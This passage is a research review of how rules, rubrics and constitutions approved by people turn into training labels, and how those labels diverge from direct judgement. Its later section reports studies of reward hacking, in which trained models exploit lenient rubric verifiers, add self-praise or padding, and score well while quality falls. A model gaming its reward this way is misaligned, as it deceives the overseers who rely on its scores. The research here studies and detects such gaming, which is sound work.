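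A more basic difficulty is that one choice can have many explanations. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both responses asked what this meant, and the rater preferred the longer one. From this choice, a model might produce the principle "prefer the more detailed response", but the rater had explained that the shorter response seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English. Someone inspecting the principle would have no reason to suspect a mistake, since it sounds sensible and fits the choice. Bell and colleagues therefore derive principles from raters' written reasons as well as their choices.

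### How much depends on the quality of the rubric

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, measured how good and bad rubrics affect a verifier's accuracy. They used pairs of responses in which the worse one had the more polished style. For each pair, a language model wrote five rubrics, and GPT-5 graded them from 1 to 5. The researchers counted rubrics graded 4 or 5 as good and those graded 1 or 2 as bad, and used 300 pairs that had at least one of each.

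| Verifier built on | No rubric | Random rubric | Good rubric | Bad rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Tulu3-8B-SFT | 50.3% | 48.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |

Bad rubrics lowered the verifiers' accuracy about as much as good ones raised it. If every approved rubric were either good or bad, these figures imply that more than 46% would have to be good to improve the first verifier, and more than 57% to improve the second. A lenient reviewer could therefore leave a verifier less accurate than it would be with no rubric.

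These figures probably overstate what human approval can achieve. GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the better response from the worse one, so its grades depended on knowing the right answer. A person who approves a rubric in advance would not have that information. (Kawabata and Sugawara go on to use known preferences to teach a verifier which rubrics to ignore.)

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having people write rubrics without seeing the responses. Two annotators worked independently on each request, and a senior reviewer combined their criteria. Seven language models then judged 1,147 pairs of responses, once with their own rubrics and once with the human ones. The human rubrics raised every model's accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 85.3%. It reached 75.4% with just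 two human criteria per request, but generating more rubrics of its own hardly improved its accuracy.

The models' rubrics often left out requirements that users implied but didn't state. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" and gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The model's rubric only checked the arithmetic, so it favoured a response that made up a rate of 3%.

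Zhang and colleagues chose pairs in which the worse response looks better in some way, such as being longer or more neatly formatted, so the difference would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. Their results also suggest a limit to what approval can achieve. Across five methods of generating rubrics, the generated criteria covered between 26% and 54% of the human ones, and most of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. Even with the best method, a reviewer who rejected every unnecessary criterion would be left with only about half of what the experts considered essential. To fill the gaps, the reviewer would have to notice what was missing and write it, which is harder than approving criteria that are already written.

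### General rules and rules for a single question

A rubric written for one question saves less work than a keyword rule, because it can score only the responses to that question. The medical rubrics in the study by Gunjal and colleagues contain about 155,000 criteria. One person would need about 260 hours to approve them all at six seconds each, the mean time for judging a keyword rule for film reviews. A medical criterion, such as a sentence about bicarbonate doses, surely takes longer to judge than a keyword. Each time a question came up in training, its rubric of seven or eight criteria scored 16 responses, or about two for every criterion.

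General rubrics would save far more work if they were accurate. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, using pairs of long AI-written research reports, each compared by at least three experts. Human-written general rubrics matched the experts' preference only 48.78% of the time, which is no different from guessing on a test set of roughly 565 pairs. Rubrics that GPT-5 wrote for each question matched it 60.8% of the time, and those from a smaller model trained to write such rubrics matched it 65.68% of the time.

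Much of this improvement came from direct judgements. GPT-5 was right 60.3% of the time when it scored the reports without any rubric, so writing a rubric for each question added almost nothing by itself. The smaller model did better after learning from the experts' choices on about 4,500 pairs, which represent at least 13,500 verdicts. The researchers had kept only the best two reports for each question, which made them hard to tell apart. Two experts agreed on 71.4% of the pairs, on average. General rubrics might do better where the difference in quality is larger, but Gunjal and colleagues found that models trained with one fixed list of criteria, such as "response is concise", were worse than models trained with separate rubrics.

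*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for general rules. Its program builds a shared bank of about 1,000 criteria and selects six for each request. By the end of training, 86 criteria were active, few enough for a person to review in an afternoon. On RubricBench, a judge using these criteria was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 83.1% for the same judge with a separate human rubric for every request.

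However, the program had learned which criteria to select and how to weight them from a dataset of more than 36,000 preference pairs. When Sun and colleagues gave the six selected criteria equal weights, accuracy fell to 64.3%, not far above the 59.0% that the judge achieved with its own rubrics. Weights mattered much less in one of the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, where a model trained without them did slightly better. This is presumably because criteria written for a particular question are all relevant to it.

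Despite their nearly identical scores, the shared criteria and the human rubrics led to opposite choices on 27% of the pairs. The shared criteria also did worse on safety, at 83.8% against 92.5%. In one case, a user wanted help polishing a personal statement. The shared criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions over a revised statement, because none of them checked whether the response had done what the user asked.

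A few approved rules therefore seem able to replace many judgements mainly where the rules come from an explicit policy, as in OpenAI's work on refusals. For open-ended requests, people can approve a manageable list of criteria, but the studies that used such a list successfully needed thousands of judgements on individual cases to learn when each criterion applies and how much it counts.

### Whether approval of a principle extends to its labels

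People may also approve a principle without agreeing with the labels it produces. In a survey of 101 people, Bell and colleagues compared two constitutions of ten principles each. Inverse Constitutional AI derived the first from raters' choices alone. Half the principles in the second came from raters' stated reasons for their choices, and half from an earlier survey of how people thought AI should behave.

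Of the 101 participants, 51 saw both constitutions in full. Forty-one of them preferred the second for their own use, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. The other 50 participants each rated six individual principles, three from each constitution, without seeing the rest. Their agreement was high for both, averaging 4.57 on a five-point scale for principles from the first constitution and 4.44 for those from the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

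The researchers then trained a language model on each constitution and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. They coded 37% of the responses from the model trained on the first constitution as containing harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 11% for the other model. Approval of the individual principles did not indicate this difference.

The likely reason is that the first constitution lacked principles about safety. It came from ratings of ordinary conversations, where safety rarely comes up. Only 2.5% of the raters' reasons mentioned safety, compared with 10.7% of the answers in the survey about how AI should behave. People who see one principle at a time can't notice that a constitution leaves something out. They may also judge a principle's importance differently. Accuracy about facts was the most common reason for preferring one whole constitution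 to the other, but the principle about it ranked only tenth out of 20 when people rated principles individually.

This survey does not directly show whether people who agree with a principle would also agree with the labels a model produces from it. The participants never saw the models' responses, which the researchers withheld because many of the prompts were highly toxic. A direct test would ask people whether they approve of a principle, have them choose between pairs of responses without referring to it, and count how often their choices match the model's labels. Approval would probably be a weak predictor of those matches. Nearly all the survey's ratings were above four out of five, so they can't distinguish principles that people would apply in the same way from ones that merely sound agreeable.

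Showing people the whole list worked better, since about four in five preferred the constitution that produced the safer model. But these constitutions had only ten principles and no weights. It would be much harder to notice what was missing from the 329 criteria that Gaebler and colleagues derived from Claude's constitution.

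## Why applying a rule can give a different label from direct judgement

A person who approves a rule seems committed to the labels it produces. The reasoning has three steps:

- I accept the rule that a school should not serve a meal high in sugar.
- This meal is high in sugar.
- So I accept the verdict that the school should not serve this meal.

The conclusion follows if the rule holds for every meal and everyone knows what "high in sugar" means. But people can accept a rule's wording before they have decided which cases it covers, whether it has exceptions, or what to do when it conflicts with another rule.

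### Vague terms, exceptions and conflicts

Someone who approves the sugar rule while thinking of doughnuts may not have considered fruit yoghurt. The broader a rule's terms, the more likely it is to cover cases the approver hasn't considered. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to run an imaginary lift under Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, one of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. When told that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, the model shut a couple in the lift to protect them. Many people who accept that law would reject the model's decision.

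He and colleagues had five language models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from an Anthropic constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened on over 85% of them. The models generally disagreed less when told how to interpret a rule, for instance narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. But a person who approved only the rule has not chosen between those interpretations.

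Rules written by professionals have the same problem. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three models check responses against OpenAI's model spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave. Their judgements agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.42). In one case, about a home-school curriculum designed to fit certain religious views, their judgements differed on whether a response can be factual if it deliberately includes only some of the facts.

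Even a clearly worded rule can give a different label from direct judgement, because people make exceptions. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave 303 people a series of policies and cases that broke them. In one, a friend has asked for flour for a birthday cake and set a limit of $10, but the flour costs $10.01. 92.3% of participants would buy it anyway. In another, a shop accepts returns only of shirts in their original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. 72.7% would process the return.

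The language models in the study nearly always enforced the policy, even for the flour. They date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may be more flexible. DiSorbo and colleagues also found that training models on as few as 50 human decisions, along with the reasons people gave, made the models' choices more like people's, even in unrelated scenarios. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) had already described the ability to tell when to break a rule as a central challenge for AI safety. A model without this ability will apply an approved rule to cases where the person who approved it would have made an exception.

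A case can also fall under two accepted rules that favour different answers. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that can tell a user either to take an aspirin or to see a doctor. The principle "be helpful" favours the aspirin, and "refer to experts" favours the doctor. The researchers had GPT-4o apply 21 principles, one at a time, to pairs of responses from two safety datasets. At least two principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of the pairs.

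Buyl and colleagues draw on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that a rule either applies to a case or doesn't, whereas a principle has a weight that people must balance against other principles. On this view, a person who accepts "be helpful" agrees that helpfulness counts in favour of a response, but not that it should always decide the matter. In the two datasets, no principle always prevailed when it conflicted with others.

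### Four invented codes of conduct

Applying a rule can change the label even when the rule is short, nobody has to weigh principles, and people make all the judgements. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) with four invented codes. An object breaks a code if it has any of three features.

| Code | Features that break it |
|---|---|
| Clothing for an office or school | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
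| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive |
| Comments on an online forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or other sensitive characteristics; threats; obscene language |

The researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each code and recruited 3,373 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each code, they compared two ways of getting a label. Some people saw only the object, not the code, and marked whether each of the three features was present. A computer then applied the code, recording a violation if they had marked any feature. Other people read the code, judged directly whether the object broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people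 labelled each object under each method, which gave 40,000 labels per code for each method.

For all four codes, applying the code to people's feature judgements produced more violations than direct judgement did. The share of people whose answers amounted to a violation differed on average by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and by between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. If people judged violations only by spotting features and applying the code, the two methods should have given the same labels on average.

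The researchers also tested each object separately. The two methods gave significantly different labels for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, with the other codes in between. The figure for comments is weak evidence, because a test at the 5% level can flag up to 5% of objects by chance. But with 20 labels per method, the test can detect only large differences. It would flag an object that 10 of 20 people called a violation by one method and 3 of 20 by the other, but not one with counts of 10 and 6.

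The differences were largest on contested objects, defined as those with at least 20% disagreement among the labels derived from features. Among contested meals, 63% got significantly different labels. People are also most likely to challenge a decision and ask for a justification when the object is contested.

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new objects, using people's direct verdicts as the correct answers. The classifiers trained on labels derived from features were less accurate and predicted too many violations. On average, they lost as much accuracy as when the researchers added noise to 20% to 40% of the training labels, or removed 50% to 95% of the data. Since the error is systematic, collecting more labels in the same way would not remove it.

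For forum comments, the choice of labels appeared to matter more than the model. Switching to direct verdicts raised accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model, though these results varied a lot between training runs. The test favoured classifiers trained on direct verdicts because it used direct verdicts as the truth. If it had used the labels derived from features instead, the ranking would probably have been reversed.

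### Why people found fewer violations

Only the people who judged violations knew what the judgement was for; those who marked features didn't. Someone might consider an outfit revealing for an office but not for a party. To check whether this mattered, the researchers had a third group mark features after learning the purpose, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. The resulting labels still differed significantly from direct verdicts for all four codes. For meals and dogs, knowing the purpose made no significant difference to the feature judgements. This group did not see the code, so the check rules out missing context but not every effect of reading the rule.

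In two checks on a subset of the objects, the result was also the same whether the question asked about "violation" or "compliance", and whether people judged the violation before or after the features.

They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone. If a person wrongly says that a dog is large, the description is inaccurate. If a person wrongly says that the dog breaks the building's code, its owner may suffer for it. Suppose that a wrong accusation costs F and a missed violation costs M. A person who wants to keep the expected cost low should report a violation only if its probability is above

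F / (F + M)

If a wrong accusation is as bad as a missed violation, the threshold for marking a violation is 50% confidence. If a wrong accusation is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 75%. Someone who is 60% sure that a dog counts as large would then mark the dog as large but not mark a violation, even though their view of the dog hasn't changed. Balagopalan and colleagues offer this as one interpretation but did not test it, which they could have done by varying the penalty for breaking the code.

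Part of the difference could come from mistakes, because people who marked features had three chances to record a violation by mistake, while people who judged directly had one. If 5% of answers were mistaken marks, an object that broke no rule would be labelled a violation 14% of the time when people marked features and 5% of the time when they judged directly. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because people also marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often when judging violations. But the people judging violations marked features as reasons for their verdict, so those who found no violation may have left the features blank.

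The study has other limits. The researchers chose objects that arguably had at least one of the features, so the methods would probably give different labels less often on ordinary photographs and comments. All the participants lived in the United States or Canada and worked on one platform. Their judgements also had no real consequences.

The participants also had no say in the codes, and nobody asked whether they approved of the codes. The experiment therefore shows that two ways of applying one rule can give different labels, but not how often people would reject the labels from a rule they had approved. That could happen more often, since a person can agree that a meal breaks the code and still think the school should serve it.

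Marking features resembles scoring a response against a rubric one criterion at a time. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, models trained on scores of that kind were worse than models trained on a single overall rating.

### Why a list of principles is not yet a decision procedure

The invented codes at least specified that any one of the features is a violation. Most constitutions have no instruction for combining their principles. Suppose people have approved three principles for summaries of film reviews: be faithful to the critic, be brief, and don't reveal the ending. Summary A is more faithful, while Summary B is shorter and keeps the ending secret. B wins if each principle gets one vote, but A wins if faithfulness takes priority. Both methods follow the approved list, and nothing in it favours one over the other.

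A decision procedure also has to settle when each principle applies and what to do when principles tie or none applies. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that a longer list of principles can't settle these questions, because someone still has to decide how the principles apply to a particular case. That decision may be made in the instructions to raters, in a tie-breaking rule or inside a model, and the final label doesn't record it.

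In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of response depends on the way principles are combined. They used Inverse Constitutional AI, with six language models, to derive principles from three datasets of human preferences, then applied the same principles in several ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose the better response. In another, a model voted on each principle separately and the majority decided. These two methods chose the same response 73.4% of the time on average, compared with 50% for coin flips.

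Neither method matched people's choices especially well. The model that read the whole list agreed with them 64.5% of the time, and the majority vote 60.7%. The two methods agreed with each other more often than either agreed with people. The model that read the whole list may have done better because it filled gaps in the list with its own idea of a good response. If so, someone who inspects the principles is checking only part of what determines the labels.

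The researchers dropped principles that rarely applied or were often wrong, and had a model revise others using cases where they failed. Many of the revised principles included conditions, such as preferring actionable steps "unless the prompt explicitly requests general concepts". These changes raised agreement between the two methods to 78.4% and made the majority vote almost as accurate as the model that read the whole list (64.6% against 65.5%).

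Models also disagreed about how to apply a single principle. When two different models both considered an original principle relevant to a pair, they agreed on which response it favoured 72.2% of the time. Clifford and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to differences in how models interpret the text. But when one model repeated the task, it agreed with itself only 80.5% of the time, so changing the model added about eight percentage points to the disagreement rate.

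### Rules read alone and rules read together

A model can also interpret a rule differently when it is given other rules alongside it. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six models 500 conversations and 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's model spec. In one conversation, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the chatbot replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violations when it was given all 57.

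For each model, between 65% and 79% of the rules had significantly different violation rates when the model was given them alone than when it was given them with the others. Models were nearly always more lenient when given the rules together. The affected rules included some that OpenAI gives its highest priority, such as trying to prevent imminent harm.

The researchers also compared each model's overall verdict with the verdict implied by its separate judgements, treating any broken rule as a violation of the whole set. The two verdicts differed in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when there were two rules, and in 40% to 80% when there were 57. Some of this increase is expected, because separate judgements give a model more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time and checks 57 rules independently, it will report at least one violation in 44%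 of conversations that break none. But accumulated mistakes can't explain why models became more lenient about individual rules.

The models' leniency resembles that of people judging meals and dogs, but the causes may differ. People became more lenient when they judged whether something violated a rule instead of whether it had a feature. The models judged violations in both conditions and became more lenient when they were given more rules.

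The order in which people approve rules and models apply them could affect the labels. Constitutional AI, for example, applies one randomly chosen principle at a time. People who approve a whole constitution may expect its principles to moderate one another, just as lawyers read each section of a statute in light of the others. A model given only one principle can't take the others into account, so it may apply that principle more strictly than those people intended.

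Liao and colleagues trained one model to make its overall verdicts match its separate judgements, which reduced the share of conversations with an inconsistency from 71% to 38%. They note that they could just as well have trained the separate judgements to match the overall verdicts. Consistency alone doesn't determine which judgements should change. In another experiment, a program revised the rules, and the two best versions stated which rules take priority and which have exemptions. These versions removed the inconsistency in about a fifth of conversations and introduced it in 4%. People could read and approve such priorities along with the rules.

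### Precise rules and open standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards, using "rule" more narrowly than this report does. A speed limit of 30 miles per hour is a rule because it sets in advance what counts as too fast. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, which leaves that decision to whoever applies it. He et al. describe a trade-off in which clear rules adapt poorly to new circumstances and broad standards are harder to interpret and enforce. Courts can use appeals and precedent to limit the problems a vague standard causes, but a model that applies a constitution usually has nothing comparable.

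A keyword rule that a person has approved will still mislabel unusual cases. A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" can allow for those cases, but the labels then depend on how the model interprets "harmful".

More detailed instructions make people's labels more uniform. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group gave their personal opinions, and pairs of them agreed on 73.9% of the posts on average. The second group followed detailed guidelines and agreed on 93.7%. The third group had only a short definition of hate speech and agreed on 72.5%, no more than the first group. A one-line principle may therefore do little to change how people judge, even if they all accept it.

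This experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, so the guidelines could still be wrong. Röttger and colleagues argue that the right approach depends on what the labels are for. They call labelling *prescriptive* when raters must apply one stated view, such as a company's content policy, and *descriptive* when raters give their own views, as in research on what people find hateful. (Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" differently, for judging features instead of violations.) A rater's departure from the written rule is an error in a prescriptive dataset but useful information in a descriptive one.

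### Whether to correct the rule or the judgement

When an approved rule and a direct judgement give different labels, the rule may have missed something people care about, or the person may have judged inconsistently, in which case applying the rule corrects the mistake. Developers who train a general chatbot have to consider both explanations, because they usually want neither a rule applied literally nor every rater's first reaction.

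In the torn shirt example, participants explained that the customer was not at fault, which the returns policy did not account for. Participants also became stricter as the breach of a rule grew, a pattern that random inconsistency would not produce. When a delivery address was 0.01 miles outside a shop's delivery area, 59.6% approved the delivery, but at 15 miles only 9.4% did.

However, a series of reasonable exceptions can add up to an unreasonable policy. In another of these scenarios, 79.1% of participants approved welfare benefits for a family whose income was one dollar over the limit. The same reasoning could then justify benefits for a family two dollars over, and so on. Each participant saw only one amount per scenario, so nobody had to decide where the exceptions should end, as a benefits office must. The office should also treat families in similar circumstances alike. A fixed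 limit gives some harsh results at the boundary but makes equal treatment easier.

Other evidence supports the rule more directly. In the study by Ghafouri and colleagues, one rater gave three different scores to the same exchange of greetings. No sensible rule could justify all three, so at least two should change.

Buyl and colleagues report what looks like the same problem on a larger scale. When some of the 21 principles favoured one response and none favoured the other, human labels went against the principles 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. The researchers call these choices arbitrary, which is probably too strong, because the raters had not been given this list of principles and may have cared about something it left out. GPT-4o's interpretation of the principles may also have been unusual. In the first dataset, its own overall choices went against the principles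 less than 1% of the time, compared with 9.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6% for DeepSeek-V3.

The difference that Balagopalan and colleagues found is unlikely to come from random inconsistency, because averaging over 20 people should cancel most random errors. But a shared tendency towards leniency can still be a mistake, because sparing the author of a borderline comment leaves its target exposed to abuse. The researchers leave open whether people should settle the facts first or reach a verdict and then give reasons. They point out that juries don't usually report their findings of fact before giving a verdict, and that US Supreme Court justices vote on a case before one of them writes the reasons.

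The philosopher John Rawls described a method for resolving such conflicts, called reflective equilibrium, that doesn't assume either side is right. A person compares general principles with judgements about particular cases and revises whichever seems less secure until the two agree. Only considered judgements count, meaning those made calmly and without a personal stake. The friend who wanted flour would probably change the limit to "about $10", while the rater who gave three scores to one greeting would change the scores. Two thoughtful people could still end up with different principles, so the method doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

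Researchers could learn more by showing people a rule they had approved, the label it gives to a case and their own earlier verdict on that case, then asking which they would change. Neither Balagopalan and colleagues nor DiSorbo and colleagues asked people to reconsider in this way. The answers would help distinguish bad rules from careless judgements, but each would require a person to study an individual case, which is the work that approving rules is supposed to save.

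## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy approved rules

A rule that labels existing data well can still be a poor target for training. Applying an approved rule to a collection of film reviews doesn't change the reviews, but reinforcement learning changes what the model writes based on the scores it receives. If a verifier gives high scores to some kind of bad response, training makes that kind of response more common.

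The word "unwatchable" is a useful sign of a negative review because critics don't choose their words to satisfy a keyword rule. A model rewarded for writing reviews that the rule marks as negative could put "unwatchable" in all of them.

### From a good label to a bad target

In an invented example of how quickly this can happen, 30% of a model's answers are good, and a rubric gives each of them 0.8. Another 69% are poor and score 0.4. The last 1% are also poor but score 1.0 because they contain something that fools the verifier. The rubric is excellent at labelling these answers, scoring a good answer above a randomly chosen poor one 98.6% of the time.

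Standard training raises the average score but penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The best solution to that trade-off gives each answer a new probability:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(k × score)

Here k measures how hard the training pushes for a high score.

| k | Good answers | Poor answers | Answers that fool the verifier | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
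| 0 (no training) | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 71% | 22% | 6% | 0.72 |
| 10 | 78% | 3% | 19% | 0.83 |
| 20 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 0.93 |
| 40 | 1% | 0% | 99% | 1.00 |

The average score rises with each row of the table, but the share of good answers rises at first and then falls sharply, so someone watching only the score would see no reason to stop training.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The problem is not limited to written rules. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the large model's scores for the language model's outputs rose and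 then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately induced reward hacking. They trained a small language model to follow instructions or answer health questions, with another language model scoring its responses by a rubric. In each run, they added a bonus for one irrelevant feature: certain words, a certain layout, a blessing, or praise of the response itself. In six of eight runs, the model learned to produce the feature, while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell.

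The bonus for self-praise did the most harm. On the medical test HealthBench, the model trained with this bonus scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without any bonus and 42.8 for the untrained model. The six models began to exploit their bonuses after 68 to 478 training steps. They tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature already appeared more often in good responses than in bad ones. In the other two runs, the model never adopted the feature, probably because responses to those tasks rarely have it. A test on ordinary responses could easily miss a flaw like this, since few of those responses would trigger it.

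### Verifiers that give credit too easily

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a model trains against real verifiers, whose flaws were not deliberately introduced. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical or scientific questions, each with its own machine-written rubric. In some runs, a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) decided which criteria each response met, and in others a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) did. A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, judged the same criteria but had no influence on the training.

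On responses from the untrained model, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria. It wrongly gave credit on 10% and wrongly withheld it on 7%. To see what training did with these errors, the researchers looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

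This rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. So by the end of training, the panel judged that the responses did not meet most of the newly credited criteria. The panel's own score for the medical model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak verifier's score kept rising. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak verifier about as much.

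With the strong verifier, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. On another set of responses that experts had graded, the weak verifier's agreement with the experts was only about four to six points lower than the strong one's. This moderate difference in labelling accuracy led to a large difference in the rate once a model was trained against each verifier.

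The researchers had a language model sort all 53,447 wrongly credited cases by cause. In 36% of them, the response met only part of a criterion, for example by naming two symptoms when the criterion required three. In 35%, the verifier credited something that the response had merely implied or left out. In the other 29%, the response was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

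Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested more directly whether verifiers check for the content that a criterion requires. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and used GPT-5.5 to delete everything that could justify the credit, leaving only general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had credited the original, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. In one example, a patient asks about check-ups after a heart procedure, and the rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, but the verifier marks the criterion as met.

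Running a panel of leading models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs only the model in training. They show it the rubric, sample ten answers to each question, and calculate how probable the same model finds those answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the answers the model writes without seeing the rubric become more like those it would write if it could see it. In the runs with the weak verifier, the gap stopped improving within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, which the weak verifier's own scores did not reveal.

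### Rubrics that leave out what a reader would notice

A better verifier can't apply a criterion that the rubric doesn't contain. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong verifier with answers from the untrained model. The three panel judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

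The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Training with the weak verifier lowered the overall rating by about twice as much.

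The rubrics' weighting probably explains this. The researchers had a model classify 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 prompts. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding faults, such as false statements, carried 8.6%. During training, the model being trained went from earning 27.6% of the available credit for inclusions to 42.5%, but its credit for avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. With those weights, the change in inclusions raised its score by about 13 points out of 100, and the change in faults lowered it by less than 0.2.

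When answers to a given question met more of the inclusion criteria, they tended to make more claims and more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The extra errors therefore seem to come from saying more. The judges' correctness scale was based on the number of errors, so a longer answer with the same error rate would get a lower rating.

The 78.4% figure calls for some caution because the judges without the rubric were still told to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The trained model had learned to write answers much like that long list. Human readers might have been more forgiving, since the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* tended to prefer longer work, but no people took part in this comparison. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each model only once, and they acknowledge that their explanation rests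 on correlations. Confirming it would require training models on rubrics that differ only in how much weight they give to faults.

### What an approver can't see in a list of criteria

A person who approved these criteria one at a time would have had little reason to object to any of them. One requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and another requires advice to see a healthcare provider. Nobody could tell from either one that a model trained on two dozen such criteria per question will write long answers padded with warnings. But credit for safety warnings rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest increase for any kind of criterion.

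*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example. A response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but says Paris is in Asia. If the rubric checks only the name of the capital, the response gets full marks. Anyone who read the response would notice the mistake, but someone who read only the rubric would have to anticipate it. This is the main disadvantage of approving rules instead of judging outputs, because a rater who compares two whole answers can object to a fault that nobody foresaw.

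Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, put a mathematical limit on the damage from missing criteria. They assume that the true quality of a response is a weighted sum of criteria, some in the rubric and some not. Let g_true be the change that one training step would make to the model if it used the true quality, and g_rubric the change it makes using the rubric. Then

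‖g_true − g_rubric‖ ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) × (total weight of the missing criteria)

The square root measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to small changes in its parameters. Rubric authors control the other factor and can lower the limit by adding important missing criteria. But the inequality covers only one step, and small errors in the same direction can add up over hundreds of steps. It also assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes and that the criteria already in the rubric have the right weights.

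### Dropping criteria at random

One remedy, from *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), is to ignore a random share of the rubric's criteria at every training step, so the model can no longer rely on any single criterion for reward. All responses to a given prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable.

The effect depends on where a response gets its advantage. Suppose two responses each score 4 points above the average for their prompt. The first gets this advantage from one criterion worth 4 points, and the second from four criteria worth 1 point each. If the program drops each criterion with 50% probability, both keep an average advantage of 2 points, but its standard deviation is 2 points for the first response and only 1 for the second. Training therefore gets a noisier signal from responses whose advantage comes from a single criterion.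 The researchers offer this as intuition, not as a proven explanation.

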